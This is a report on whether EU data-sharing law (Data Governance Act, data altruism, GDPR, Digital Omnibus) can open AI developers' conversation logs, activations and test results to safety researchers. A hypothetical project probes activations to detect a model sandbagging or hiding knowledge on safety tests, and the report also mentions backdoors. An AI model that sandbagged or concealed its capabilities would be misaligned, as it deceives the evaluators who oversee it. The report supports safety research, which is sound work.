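# Researcher access to proprietary AI model data under European data-sharing law

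## What do safety researchers want from AI developers, and which European laws matter?

Researcher access to proprietary AI model data means giving outside researchers who study AI safety information that AI developers keep private. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable models to the public through chatbots and programming interfaces. Customers see their own questions and the model's answers, while the company also holds other customers' questions, the data the model was trained on, the numbers that make up the model, and the results of tests its staff ran before release. All of this is called "frontier model data" here.

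No European Union law gives independent researchers a general right to frontier model data, but some of the EU's many laws on data sharing address related problems. One regulates neutral intermediaries for data sharing. Another requires the largest online platforms to give regulator-approved researchers access to some of their data. How much such laws help depends on which data a researcher needs.

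### What developers hold

Conversation logs record what users typed and what the chatbot replied. A researcher with an ordinary account can pose as a troubled user, see how the chatbot responds, and repeat this a thousand times. These tests show what the chatbot can do but reveal very little about how often it does it, which depends on what real people write, how long their conversations last, and which version of the model answers them.

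Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learned, along with the developer's records of how it chose and filtered that material. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what outsiders could do with it. The paper focuses on external evaluators, outside bodies that a developer or the European Commission engages to test a model, but much of its analysis also applies to independent researchers. For example, a developer could estimate how much dual-use material (information with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as some microbiology) its filters missed. An evaluator who knows this can infer which dangerous skills the model may have learned and design tests for them. At the highest level of access, the developer lets the evaluator run controlled queries on the dataset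 itself.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. When a user sends a message, the model uses its weights to turn the message into long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, and finally into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The user sees only the tokens that the system picks.

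The hidden probabilities are useful even to someone with no interest in the model's inner workings. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving one particular dangerous answer. A tester who can only ask and read will need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. A tester who can obtain the probabilities for a text of their own choosing takes that answer, runs it through the model and adds up the logarithms:

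log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token *t* | prompt, earlier tokens)

Log-probabilities give the probability of an output in one pass through the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that this kind of gain allows firmer results from fewer samples. Activations let researchers look inside the model for patterns that correspond to honesty or lying. Gradients measure how the output would shift if each internal number changed slightly, and researchers can use them to search for harmful behaviour that they miss when they only question the model.

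Very little of this requires a copy of the weights. Researchers can read activations or fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Researchers call this structured access.

Developers also keep versions of a model that they do not release to the public. When a public chatbot fails to explain how to make a toxin, it may be unable to or it may be refusing. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, helps researchers tell which. The raw chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, also helps.

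Finally, developers hold test results and incident records, including internal evaluation reports, transcripts of staff trying to break the model, error rates of safety filters, and lists of known vulnerabilities. Outsiders can use these to check a company's public claims. Charnock and colleagues note that some developers publish results only from tests with safeguards switched on, which makes a system appear less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypasses them. They also describe a much more limited disclosure, in which OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation gives an evaluator some context, but verifying it requires the underlying report.

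Researchers can rarely substitute one kind of data for another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset. Access to the internals makes it easier. A law that gave every university in Europe access to test reports would not advance this research.

### Three levels of access

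Charnock and colleagues sort access into three packages, which they call Access Levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it before release; try versions saved during training and helpful-only versions; read the chain of thought; switch safety filters on and off | Topics included in and excluded from training data; the model's intended behaviour, standing instructions and tools; assertions about internal tests; the design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models that pose low risk |
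| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune it on custom data; change how it picks tokens; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Configurations for tools and data connections; settings used when the model runs; detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | View and change activations and other internal states; fine-tune it towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing; test the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

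The levels are proposals for what counts as the "appropriate" access that outside evaluators should have under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their labels are imprecise. For example, AL1 is labelled as giving "minimal" information, but it includes the architecture and performance figures of safety filters, which the paper's own catalogue ranks as "substantial" disclosure.

Charnock and colleagues claim that wider access would mainly make evaluations more accurate. Evaluators with deeper access miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and with more time and context they are also less likely to report dangers that do not exist. They also claim that wider access would increase trust, because a company cannot simply publish its best run if outsiders can rerun the test on the same version of the model.

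They weigh this against the danger of leaks and misuse. An evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, and activations and gradients make reverse engineering even easier. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Wider access also takes up the time of staff who may have no experience arranging it.

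The authors think that interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices from other audited industries can contain most of these risks, and they judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach". That seems right for AL2, since developers have already offered many of its elements. Their more general argument is weaker. They reason that because companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires, the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. But the access companies now grant voluntarily is modest, so it doesn't show whether they would find AL3 worthwhile. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In January 2026 the authors knew of no white-box pilot by external evaluators on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed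 private arrangements.

A more important limit for this report is that the levels cover only what a developer gives to an evaluator whom somebody has already engaged, so they don't apply to a university group that nobody has invited. The scheme also leaves out conversation logs, because it deals with what dangerous people could do with a model rather than how the model affects its ordinary users.

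### Two test projects

Two invented projects show how differently the same law can treat two reasonable requests.

Project A needs conversation logs. A university team wants to measure how often a chatbot reinforces users' delusions, such as the belief that strangers are sending the user coded messages. It wants to know both the share of all conversations in which this happens, which indicates the scale of the harm, and the share among conversations where a user voices a delusion, which is a better measure of the chatbot's behaviour. The team also wants to follow users across conversations to see whether their beliefs harden, so it needs logs in which a stable code replaces each user's name.

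Suppose, for illustration, that the harmful pattern occurs in one conversation in 10,000. For a rare event with frequency *p* in a random sample of *n* conversations, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(*np*). To reduce that error to 10 per cent, the team needs about 100 cases, and so a sample of about a million conversations. Software could do the first sorting and leave people to read a few thousand, but somebody must still process the full million, and many will reveal things about the users' health. Health data is one of the special categories that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects more strictly than other personal data. Data can fall into these categories even if the user never states a diagnosis. According to the European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*, the EU's Court of Justice has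 recognised that online activity can reveal such information when companies collect and combine it.

Project B needs internal activations. Its team wants to test whether a model conceals what it computes, for example by deliberately doing badly on a safety test, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The team writes its own prompts. In some it tells the model to answer as well as it can, and in others to hide what it knows. While the model answers, the team records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers **h**, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two conditions apart:

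*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **w** and *b* are values that the team fits to its examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The team then runs new tests without any instruction to hide the answer. A high probe value is some evidence of concealment if the model's output denies knowledge of the answer, but it is not conclusive, because the probe may be detecting the wording of the prompts. So the team also alters the activations along the direction **w** and checks whether the model's answer changes.

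The last step affects what access the team needs, because Charnock and colleagues classify observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. But their AL2 package excludes activations, so Project B needs AL3, or AL2 with a special addition. The team could instead study models with public weights, where such methods have been most useful so far. That would teach it something about the method, but not whether the closed model people actually use is hiding anything.

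The two projects face mostly different obstacles. Project A needs existing records about real people, so its main difficulty is privacy. Project B involves no users if the team writes the prompts, and its difficulties are security and trade secrets. Project B also needs activations, which are produced when the model runs and which a developer has no general reason to store. A legal right to data that a company already holds may therefore be of no use to a team that needs the company to produce new data or let the team produce it.

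### Voluntary and compulsory sharing

Some European rules only organise voluntary sharing, so they give a researcher no claim to access if the AI developer refuses. They set conditions for go-betweens, standardise consent forms or create trustworthy organisations to which people can give data, all to encourage data holders to share more. A data holder is the person or company entitled to grant access, here usually the AI developer. A data user is whoever receives access for a stated purpose, here the researcher.

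Other rules require the holder to share data, and a regulator or court can enforce them. These matter more to a researcher facing an unwilling company, but each covers only the holders, data and recipients it specifies. For example, a developer can be legally required to give documents to a regulator but not to a university.

| Law | Applies since | Who must do what, for whom | Type of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
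| Data Governance Act | September 2023 | Data intermediation services (neutral go-betweens) must notify a national authority and stay neutral between data holders and data users; no developer has to share anything | Voluntary |
| Data Act | September 2025 | Companies that hold data from connected products must give it to the products' users and to third parties those users choose; companies must also supply data to public bodies that show an exceptional need | Compulsory |
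| Digital Services Act | February 2024 | Very large online platforms and search engines must give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risk in this Act's sense, societal harm from a very large service | Compulsory |
| AI Act | In stages since February 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and publish a summary of training content; for models with systemic risk in this Act's sense, large-scale harm from high-impact capabilities, they must also test the model and report serious incidents | Compulsory, mainly towards regulators |
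| GDPR | May 2018 | Anyone who decides how to use personal data must have a legal ground for it and must give individuals a copy of their own data on request | Compulsory towards the individual; a limit on all other sharing |

Of the five laws, only the Digital Services Act both requires data sharing and names researchers as the recipients. A vetted researcher is one whom a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, has approved for a specific project. The duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

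The GDPR does not fit neatly into either group. It gives individuals a powerful right to compel access to their own data. The Netzpolitik article *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used it to demand their data and an account of the systems that managed them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. But each driver was asking about their own case, and the right does not extend to researchers who want large numbers of other people's conversations.

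Even a developer that voluntarily shares data with that researcher must comply with the GDPR. One of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data is "legitimate interest". The organisation must show that it pursues a legitimate interest, that using the data is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not override it. Sensitive data, such as the health details in Project A's logs, also needs a separate exception under Article 9. Sharing under either kind of rule must meet these GDPR requirements too.

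### The Digital Omnibus and the law in force

Some of these laws may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its rules into the Data Act, among many other changes. Parliament gave the file jointly to its industry and civil liberties committees, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Their joint draft report appeared on 25 June 2026 and added new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members have since proposed to the GDPR and online-privacy parts alone. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date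 of its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text cannot start until Parliament, which decides on an equal footing with the Council, also has a position. The talks were still waiting for that step on 24 November, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). They may not start until 2027, since Tar (2026), in *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*, reported in March that lawmakers were aiming for a joint committee vote in February 2027.

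The Omnibus has not yet passed, but it is easily confused with a sister proposal on AI that has. The EU adopted that proposal on 29 June 2026, according to the technology-law society SCL. It became Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July and amended the AI Act. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

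The relevant laws in force in December 2026 are the AI Act as amended in July, the Data Governance Act, the Data Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. The changes that the Digital Omnibus would make are not in force, so a researcher who approaches a developer now still deals with the Data Governance Act as a separate law and with the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

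## Can a data intermediary open a developer's data to researchers?

According to the European Commission's *Data Governance Act explained*, many companies fear that sharing their data would lose them a competitive advantage and expose the data to misuse. The Data Governance Act addresses this problem, which AI developers share, by regulating neutral intermediaries that may not exploit the data themselves. A developer unwilling to send a million conversations to a university might leave them with an intermediary.

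### The rules for data intermediation services

Article 2(11) of the *European Data Governance Act* defines a data intermediation service as one that aims to establish commercial relationships for data sharing. It must do so between an undetermined number of data subjects and data holders on one side and data users on the other. Data subjects are the people whom personal data describes, such as a chatbot's users. Article 10 lists three kinds of service:

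- services that connect data holders with data users, for example through a shared platform or database;
- services that connect individuals with data users and help those individuals exercise their GDPR rights;
- data cooperatives, in which individuals or small firms join together to negotiate how others use their data.

A developer would deposit its logs through a service that connects data holders with data users. Services for individuals and cooperatives could bypass the developer, because the GDPR entitles chatbot users to copies of their own conversations, which they can pass on. But Project A, the hypothetical study of how often a chatbot reinforces delusions, would then cover only people who volunteered, and someone who believes that strangers are watching them is unlikely to volunteer.

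A provider must notify the authority of the EU country where it has its main establishment. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a legal representative in a country where it offers the service. Under Article 11(4), it may start without permission once it has submitted the notification, which covers all member states. It needs the authority to confirm that it complies with the Act only if it wants to use the label "data intermediation services provider recognised in the Union". The Commission's explainer presents this confirmation as necessary to start operating, which is stricter than the article.

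Article 12 contains fifteen conditions. The most important ones concern neutrality:

- The provider may not use the data for anything except making it available to data users.
- It must run the service through a separate legal person, such as a company distinct from its owners' other businesses.
- It may charge fees, but its prices cannot depend on whether a customer also buys its other services.
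- Its procedure for gaining access to the service must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory.

The provider may also store, curate or pseudonymise data, but only if the data holder or data subject requests or approves this. It must keep a log of its activity and let customers retrieve their data if it becomes insolvent. An authority that finds a breach can fine the provider or suspend the service, and can close the service if serious or repeated breaches continue after a warning.

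### Are weights, activations and logs "data"?

These rules help only if frontier model data counts as "data" under the Act, which defines the term as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information" and any compilation of them. Conversation logs clearly qualify, since they record what users typed and what the model replied. Test results and incident reports clearly qualify too.

A developer may share its logs only if EU or national law gives it the right to grant access to them. For logs about identifiable users, the developer needs a legal basis under the GDPR, because the Data Governance Act creates none for processing personal data (Article 1(3)). If the developer could not lawfully send the logs directly to a university, using an intermediary would not make the transfer lawful.

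Activations become data when somebody records them, because the recording represents a fact about what the model computed, and an intermediary could pass on such recordings. But Project B, the hypothetical study of whether a model conceals what it knows, needs the developer to run the model on the research team's own prompts. If the developer does this and the intermediary relays the results, the arrangement fits the Act well. An intermediary that held the weights and ran the model itself would be producing new data. Article 12(e) allows an intermediary to offer extra tools that facilitate the exchange of data, such as storage, conversion and anonymisation, but running a frontier model is very different from those examples.

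The broad definition of data probably covers weights themselves, though this is less certain. Weights are digital and represent information that the training process extracted from text and images, and nothing in the definition excludes information that also performs a function. One reason for doubt is that people obtain weights to run them, like software, whereas the definition's examples are sound, visual and audiovisual recordings. In practice, few developers would hand their weights to an outside company.

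Developers may be able to give researchers access without transferring their data. Article 2(13) of the Data Governance Act defines access as the use of data under specified technical, legal or organisational requirements, "without necessarily implying the transmission or downloading of data". Structured access, which leaves the weights on the developer's servers, fits that definition.

An intermediary that specialised in training data could fall outside the regime. The Act excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content, and much training data consists of books, articles and images.

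### One developer and a few universities

Article 2(11)(c) excludes the simplest arrangement, a portal that one developer sets up for three universities of its choice. The provision excludes both services that a single data holder uses exclusively to open up its own data and services for a closed group, including collaborations that the members establish by contract. To come within the Act, the intermediary would need to be open to other developers and to any university that meets its published criteria.

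Free access for researchers may also be a problem, because the service must aim to establish "commercial relationships". *Reflections on the Data Governance Act* (2023) treats this as the key phrase in the definition and concludes that the Act excludes services without a commercial relationship between data holders and data users. On that reading, the Act would not cover an intermediary through which developers gave universities free access. Article 2(10) arguably supports a broader reading, because it defines data sharing to include sharing "free of charge". A developer could avoid the question by charging a small fee, though it would be strange if a token payment decided whether the neutrality rules applied.

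An arrangement outside the Act is still lawful. The developer and the universities can sign the same contracts and copy Article 12 into them. However, no authority would check under the Act that the intermediary was neutral, and the intermediary could not use the EU label.

### A worked example

Suppose a foundation sets up a company, the depository, that is open to all AI developers and all European universities. Four developers join, and one deposits a million conversations. Three universities, including the Project A team's, apply to use them.

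The depository first notifies its national authority. It then signs a deposit agreement with the developer that specifies the data, the kinds of research allowed, the duration and who pays. Because the logs contain personal data, the GDPR also requires a data processing contract if the depository stores and pseudonymises them on the developer's instructions. Each university signs an agreement that combines the depository's terms with a standard licence from the developer. Each university also needs its own legal basis under the GDPR for the research and an Article 9 exception for the health information in the logs.

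The developer decides who receives access unless it has given up that power by contract. The depository must give the three universities fair access to its own service, but this duty does not oblige the developer to license its logs to everyone who asks. If the developer accepts two universities and rejects the third because that team's last paper embarrassed the developer, the team has no claim against it under Article 12. The deposit agreement could prevent this by giving the decision to an independent panel.

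The depository's records could also compromise the researchers' independence. Under Article 12(c), a provider may use the data it collects about its customers' activity, such as dates, times and duration, only to develop its service, and must make that data available to data holders on request. This appears to allow the developer to ask when the Project A team worked on the logs and for how long. If the depository also recorded the team's searches, the developer might learn what the team was about to publish. The depository should therefore collect as little of this information as it can, although Article 12(o) requires it to keep a log of its intermediation activity.

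If a student at one university copies some of the conversations and posts them online, liability depends on the contracts, national law and the GDPR, because Articles 10 to 15 contain no rule on damages. A user whose conversation leaks can claim compensation from the university, the depository or the developer if that organisation's breach of the GDPR caused the harm. The developer can sue the university for breaking the licence. The depository's supervisory authority can fine it for breaching Article 12, but has no power under Article 14 over the university or the developer.

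### What the developer still controls

The example works because the developer agreed to take part. If it had refused, the universities would have had no remedy.

A developer that agrees to share its data still keeps a good deal of control over it. If an intermediary provides a tool for collecting permissions from data holders, Article 12(n) requires it to provide one for withdrawing them. A developer could use this tool to end access to, say, test reports halfway through a study, unless it had promised in the contract not to.

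The developer also chooses what to deposit. In the earlier illustration for Project A, a random sample of a million conversations contained about 100 harmful ones. Suppose the developer first removes every conversation its safety filter flagged, and the filter catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. The deposit will then contain about 20 harmful conversations. The team would estimate a rate of one in 50,000, with a relative standard error of 1/√20, or about 22 per cent. The true rate is five times the estimate, far outside that margin. A larger deposit would only make the wrong figure look more precise. To prevent this, the depository would have to draw the sample itself from the complete logs, under rules the developer could not change afterwards.

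When a developer wants to share data, an intermediary offers three practical benefits. First, because a neutral party holds the data, the developer cannot quietly alter it after learning what researchers are looking for, and universities can check one another's results on the same version. Second, common terms reduce negotiation. If five developers each signed a separate agreement with each of 40 universities, they would need 200 agreements, but with a depository and standard terms they would need 45. With one developer and three universities, however, a depository would increase the number from three to four. Third, developers could rely on one security audit of the depository instead of auditing every university's systems, provided that researchers analysed the data there and did not take copies away.

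### Why intermediaries struggle

The European Commission must keep a public register of data intermediaries, with a description of each service and which of the three kinds in Article 10 it belongs to. The Commission's explainer mentions the register but does not give the number of providers or divide them by type. It gives data marketplaces as an example but names no intermediary that handles AI model data, so the place to look for one is the register's descriptions.

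Intermediaries can earn money by charging to bring data holders and users together, but they cannot sell the data or build products from it. They must offer any other services through a separate legal entity. *Data Marketplaces and the Data Governance Act* (Andrés Azcoitia and Ribera Martínez, 2023) examines the rules from the perspective of these businesses and describes a market whose structure was still developing as it moved away from traditional, horizontally integrated models.

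In a separate paper, summarised by The Living Library, Andrés Azcoitia asks whether the regime can achieve its aims of trust, neutrality and sustainability. He identifies where it fits poorly with existing data markets and explores how lawmakers could amend the Act, or authorities could interpret it, so that an intermediary could be both neutral and economically viable. These two goals are very hard to reconcile for research access, because universities can pay little and the developers would probably cover most of the depository's costs. A depository can meet every condition in Article 12 and still hesitate to offend the company that pays for it. Public funding or a levy on all participating developers would reduce this dependence.

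Andrés Azcoitia also anticipates difficulties with intermediaries that deliver machine learning models instead of data. Article 2(11)(a) excludes from the Act's definition services that transform data to add substantial value and license the result without creating a commercial relationship between the data holders and data users. An intermediary would therefore probably fall outside the regime if it combined logs from several developers, trained a model to detect delusional conversations and licensed that model to universities. Researchers might still find the model more useful than the raw logs, and it might also be better for privacy.

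The other case he raises is confidential computing, which protects data even while a program is processing it, so the computer's operator cannot read it. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) proposes "zero-trust" intermediaries that use related techniques to reduce the risk of data loss. This is a stronger guarantee against misuse than a separate company provides, because an intermediary cannot misuse logs it cannot read, but Article 12(a) would still require the separate company. One drawback for researchers is that a depository that cannot read the logs may have trouble noticing that the developer removed the worst conversations.

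There is little evidence on what holds data intermediaries back. *The Data Omnibus*, a MediaLaws article, draws on an empirical paper to which its author contributed. That paper attributes intermediaries' difficulties to a lack of structural support, particularly from the member states and the Commission, and does not identify compulsory registration as a key obstacle. The article summarises these findings briefly and does not give the number of intermediaries studied. But the findings are consistent with the depository's finances, since it would spend little on notification compared with running secure systems, and its customers can barely pay.

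### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission sees the problem differently, and its Digital Omnibus would make the regime voluntary and less strict. The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 would also streamline the rules on intermediation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The details in the table come from an earlier draft of that position, dated 22 June (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), so the October wording may differ.

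| Issue | Data Governance Act, in force | Council draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory notification; the provider may then start at once | Voluntary registration; the authority decides within 12 weeks and may extend this once by up to 12 more |
| Other services | The intermediation service needs a separate legal person | Functional separation is enough; micro and small firms are exempt |
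| Provider's own use of the data | Prohibited | Prohibited for registered providers |
| Records of customers' activity | Only for developing the service; data holders may request them | Only for developing the service; no right for data holders to request them |
| Insolvency | The provider must ensure continuity and let customers retrieve data | No equivalent condition for registration |
| Continued breach | Fines, suspension or closure | Loss of the label and removal from the register |

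According to the draft's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law, an evaluation found that the existing definition had weaknesses and that the rules were too strict for providers to find a sustainable financial model. The recitals also state that compulsory rules created unnecessary compliance costs in an emerging market, where a voluntary label would be enough to let neutral providers distinguish themselves. Functional separation would allow one company to run both an intermediation service and other services, for instance through units with their own staff and systems. However, under the draft, a company that the EU has designated as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act could not register and also sell such additional services.

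EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, objects to most of this. Its paper *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* warns of a "trust gap" if the EU keeps the label but weakens the duties behind it, because people may share data in the false belief that the label protects them. EDRi argues that functional separation is harder to audit than legal separation, and that dominant platforms could become intermediaries while keeping their conflicts of interest. It wants registration, with all its duties, to be compulsory for every data intermediation service. It also complains that the Commission has not established why the existing rules failed to attract users, or what prevents companies from sharing data in practice.

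That last complaint is persuasive, especially since MediaLaws' findings also cast doubt on registration as the main obstacle. The draft addresses the shortage of support only in a recital, which states that governments should be able to fund intermediaries that are legally separate from them, and the draft does not require any government to do so.

The strength of EDRi's objection to functional separation depends on who runs the intermediary. A university computing centre could host the depository without founding a new company, which would make the project cheaper and carry little risk. The risk is greater with a cloud company that also sells computing power to the developer, because it has a conflict of interest. Legal separation would not remove that conflict, but an auditor can inspect a separate company's accounts and contracts more easily than the divisions between units of a large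 company. The draft's restriction on gatekeepers would cover only some of these cloud companies.

The draft's changes to the conditions are mixed for researchers. Developers would lose their right to request records of researchers' activity, which would make critical work safer. But the draft leaves out the intermediary's duties to continue its service if it becomes insolvent and to inform data holders without delay about unauthorised access to their non-personal data. A developer that deposits sensitive test reports will care about both protections, so the depository would have to promise them by contract.

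The new definition could also help smaller projects. It would replace "commercial relationships" with "relationships of an economic character", a slightly broader phrase that may or may not cover free access. It would also drop the explicit exclusion of services that only one data holder uses. Services that several organisations jointly procure for their exclusive use would still be excluded. A recital explains that a group is closed if only its members, not the service provider, can admit others. A depository that started with one developer and three universities might therefore qualify for the label, as long as the depository itself could admit a fourth university. This is not certain, because the definition still refers to an undetermined number of participants.

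In comments submitted to the Council of the EU, the Czech government asked lawmakers to keep the Data Governance Act's definition of "data user", which would otherwise disappear when the Omnibus repeals the Act. Data user is the only role in the intermediation rules that a university researcher would normally have.

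## Can data altruism supply the data that researchers need?

The rules on data intermediaries cover services that aim to establish "commercial relationships", so they are an awkward fit for free university access. The Data Governance Act has another scheme, data altruism, for people and organisations that want to share data for the public good without profiting from it. Article 15 exempts non-profit bodies that collect data in this way from the rules on intermediaries, unless they aim to establish commercial relationships between donors and data users. A foundation that ran a free depository could therefore operate as a data altruism organisation instead. The law treats its two possible groups of donors, AI developers and the people who talk to their chatbots, very differently.

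### How the scheme works

Article 2(16) of the *European Data Governance Act* defines data altruism as the voluntary sharing of data for objectives of general interest, without a reward beyond compensation for the costs of making the data available. These objectives include healthcare, public policy making and scientific research in the general interest. A study of chatbot safety would probably qualify, though the definition also refers to national law, so the objectives may vary by country.

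Donating personal data requires the consent of the people it describes, so a developer cannot donate its users' conversations on their behalf. For non-personal data, the data holder's permission is enough.

Any non-profit body may collect donated data without registering. Registration allows it to call itself a "data altruism organisation recognised in the Union" and to use a common logo. To register under Article 18, an organisation must:

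- carry out data altruism activities;
- be a legal person established to meet objectives of general interest;
- operate on a non-profit basis and be legally independent of any for-profit entity;
- keep its altruism work functionally separate from its other activities;
- follow a rulebook written by the Commission, from 18 months after the rulebook enters into force.

The independence condition stops a developer from registering its own subsidiary as a data altruism organisation. The developer could still fund a registered organisation, but the organisation would have to list its sources of income on a public website. The national authority has 12 weeks to decide on a complete application, and a registration is valid in every member state.

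A registered organisation must record who was able to process the data, when, for what declared purpose and for what fee. Each year it sends the authority a report that lists every recipient and summarises their results. These records pose less risk to critical researchers than an intermediary's records do, because Article 20 gives donors no right to see them.

Article 21 requires the organisation to tell donors the purpose before anyone processes their data and to give them an easy way to withdraw. The organisation may not use the data for objectives the donors did not allow. If it keeps breaking the rules after a warning, it loses the label and its place in the registers, and member states must set penalties.

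The Act also requires the Commission to produce a rulebook (Article 22) and a consent form (Article 25). The rulebook would specify what donors must be told, how organisations must secure the data and which technical standards they should use. The consent form would be modular, so that a hospital and a transport project could adapt the same text. It would also let donors agree to one specific use and later withdraw. The form would have been especially useful to a university that wanted to collect chat histories in several countries.

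### Who has registered

In May 2025, 20 months after the Act began to apply, only one data altruism organisation had registered, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). The Commission abandoned the rulebook because of this low uptake, although Article 22 still obliges it to adopt one. Data intermediaries are more numerous, but there are still fewer than expected. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, counted 27, compared with an expected 100 to 150.

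The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes DATALOG, one of the first data altruism organisations on the EU register. It is a non-profit association in Barcelona, initially promoted by Pompeu Fabra University among others, and works with urban data on problems such as energy poverty and sustainable mobility. Citizens and organisations can donate data through its MiDATALOG service. Researchers can experiment with synthetic or anonymised data in a sandbox, or analyse real data in a protected environment from which they cannot extract it.

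DATALOG does not collect chatbot logs, but its technical setup would suit them. A team could develop its software on invented conversations in the sandbox, then run it on real conversations in the protected environment.

Respondents to a Commission consultation named administrative or legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to altruistic sharing, followed by low trust and problems with financial sustainability. Governments were also slow to set up the authorities that the Act requires, so willing non-profits in some countries may have had nowhere to apply. The Commission opened proceedings against 18 member states over the delay in May 2024, and six had still not notified it of their authorities by November 2025.

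### What could a developer donate?

A developer can donate non-personal data on its own authority. This would normally include the thresholds of its safety filters, test results without staff names, and activations recorded while the model answered prompts that researchers wrote. According to the text in Prighter's *Recital 46*, the developer can also permit uses that have not yet been decided. This helps safety researchers, because the results of one experiment often determine what the next should test.

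Conversation logs are much harder to donate. A developer could remove the names and give away the rest if the result were anonymous. But Ruohonen and Mickelsson (2023) point out that efficient re-identification algorithms already exist and that advances in machine learning will probably improve them. A long chat about someone's illness, job and divorce may identify its author without any name. Project A, the study of chatbots and delusions, also needs a stable code for each user. As long as the developer can link that code to an account, the logs are pseudonymised and remain personal data for the developer.

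The developer would therefore need its users' consent. It could ask for this in the chatbot, through a setting that sends a user's conversations to an altruism organisation. This would reach far more people than a university could by advertising for volunteers, and the logs would include details such as the model version. But the developer would have to build the setting, and could word it so that hardly anyone agreed.

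The Act gives developers little reason to donate data. They can recover only their costs. The label belongs to the organisation that collects the data, so the donor can't display it. The Act also offers no immunity if a donated incident report reveals that the developer broke the law.

The company's remaining motives are reputation, free research on its own products, and perhaps the hope of discouraging compulsory rules. These motives favour data that does the company little harm or makes it look good. A developer might plausibly donate a set of test questions that every developer could use, but it is unlikely to donate a list of known vulnerabilities. The developer can also withdraw its permission later, since Article 21 requires easy withdrawal for data holders as well as individuals.

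Project B, which tests whether a model conceals what it knows, is possible under data altruism only if the developer agrees to support it. The developer could run the team's prompts and donate the recorded activations. The team's last step, altering the activations, requires a running model, so the developer would also have to provide an interface. An ordinary contract with the university would provide the same data and access.

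### Can users donate their own chats?

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, users can obtain their chats whether or not the developer wants them to take part in research. If the developer processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, Article 20, the right to data portability, also entitles users to a structured, machine-readable copy of the data they provided. They can pass this copy to someone else, or ask the developer to send it directly where technically feasible. The developer normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if a request is complex. If a chatbot has an export function, users don't need to make a formal request.

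The two rights may cover different parts of a conversation. Article 20 covers data the user provided, which clearly includes the prompts, but the chatbot's replies are harder to fit. Article 15 is wider because it covers any information about the user, whoever produced it. A reply that discusses a user's belief in coded messages is probably personal data about that user, as is a warning that a safety filter attached to the account, but a reply that explains how to boil an egg probably isn't. Ruohonen and Mickelsson note that the portability right has proved problematic in practice, particularly for reusing data.

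Even a complete export may lack information that Project A needs, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model or chats that the user deleted. Donors can also remove embarrassing conversations from the file before they hand it over. Direct transfer from the developer would prevent donors from editing the file, but they could still delete chats before the transfer.

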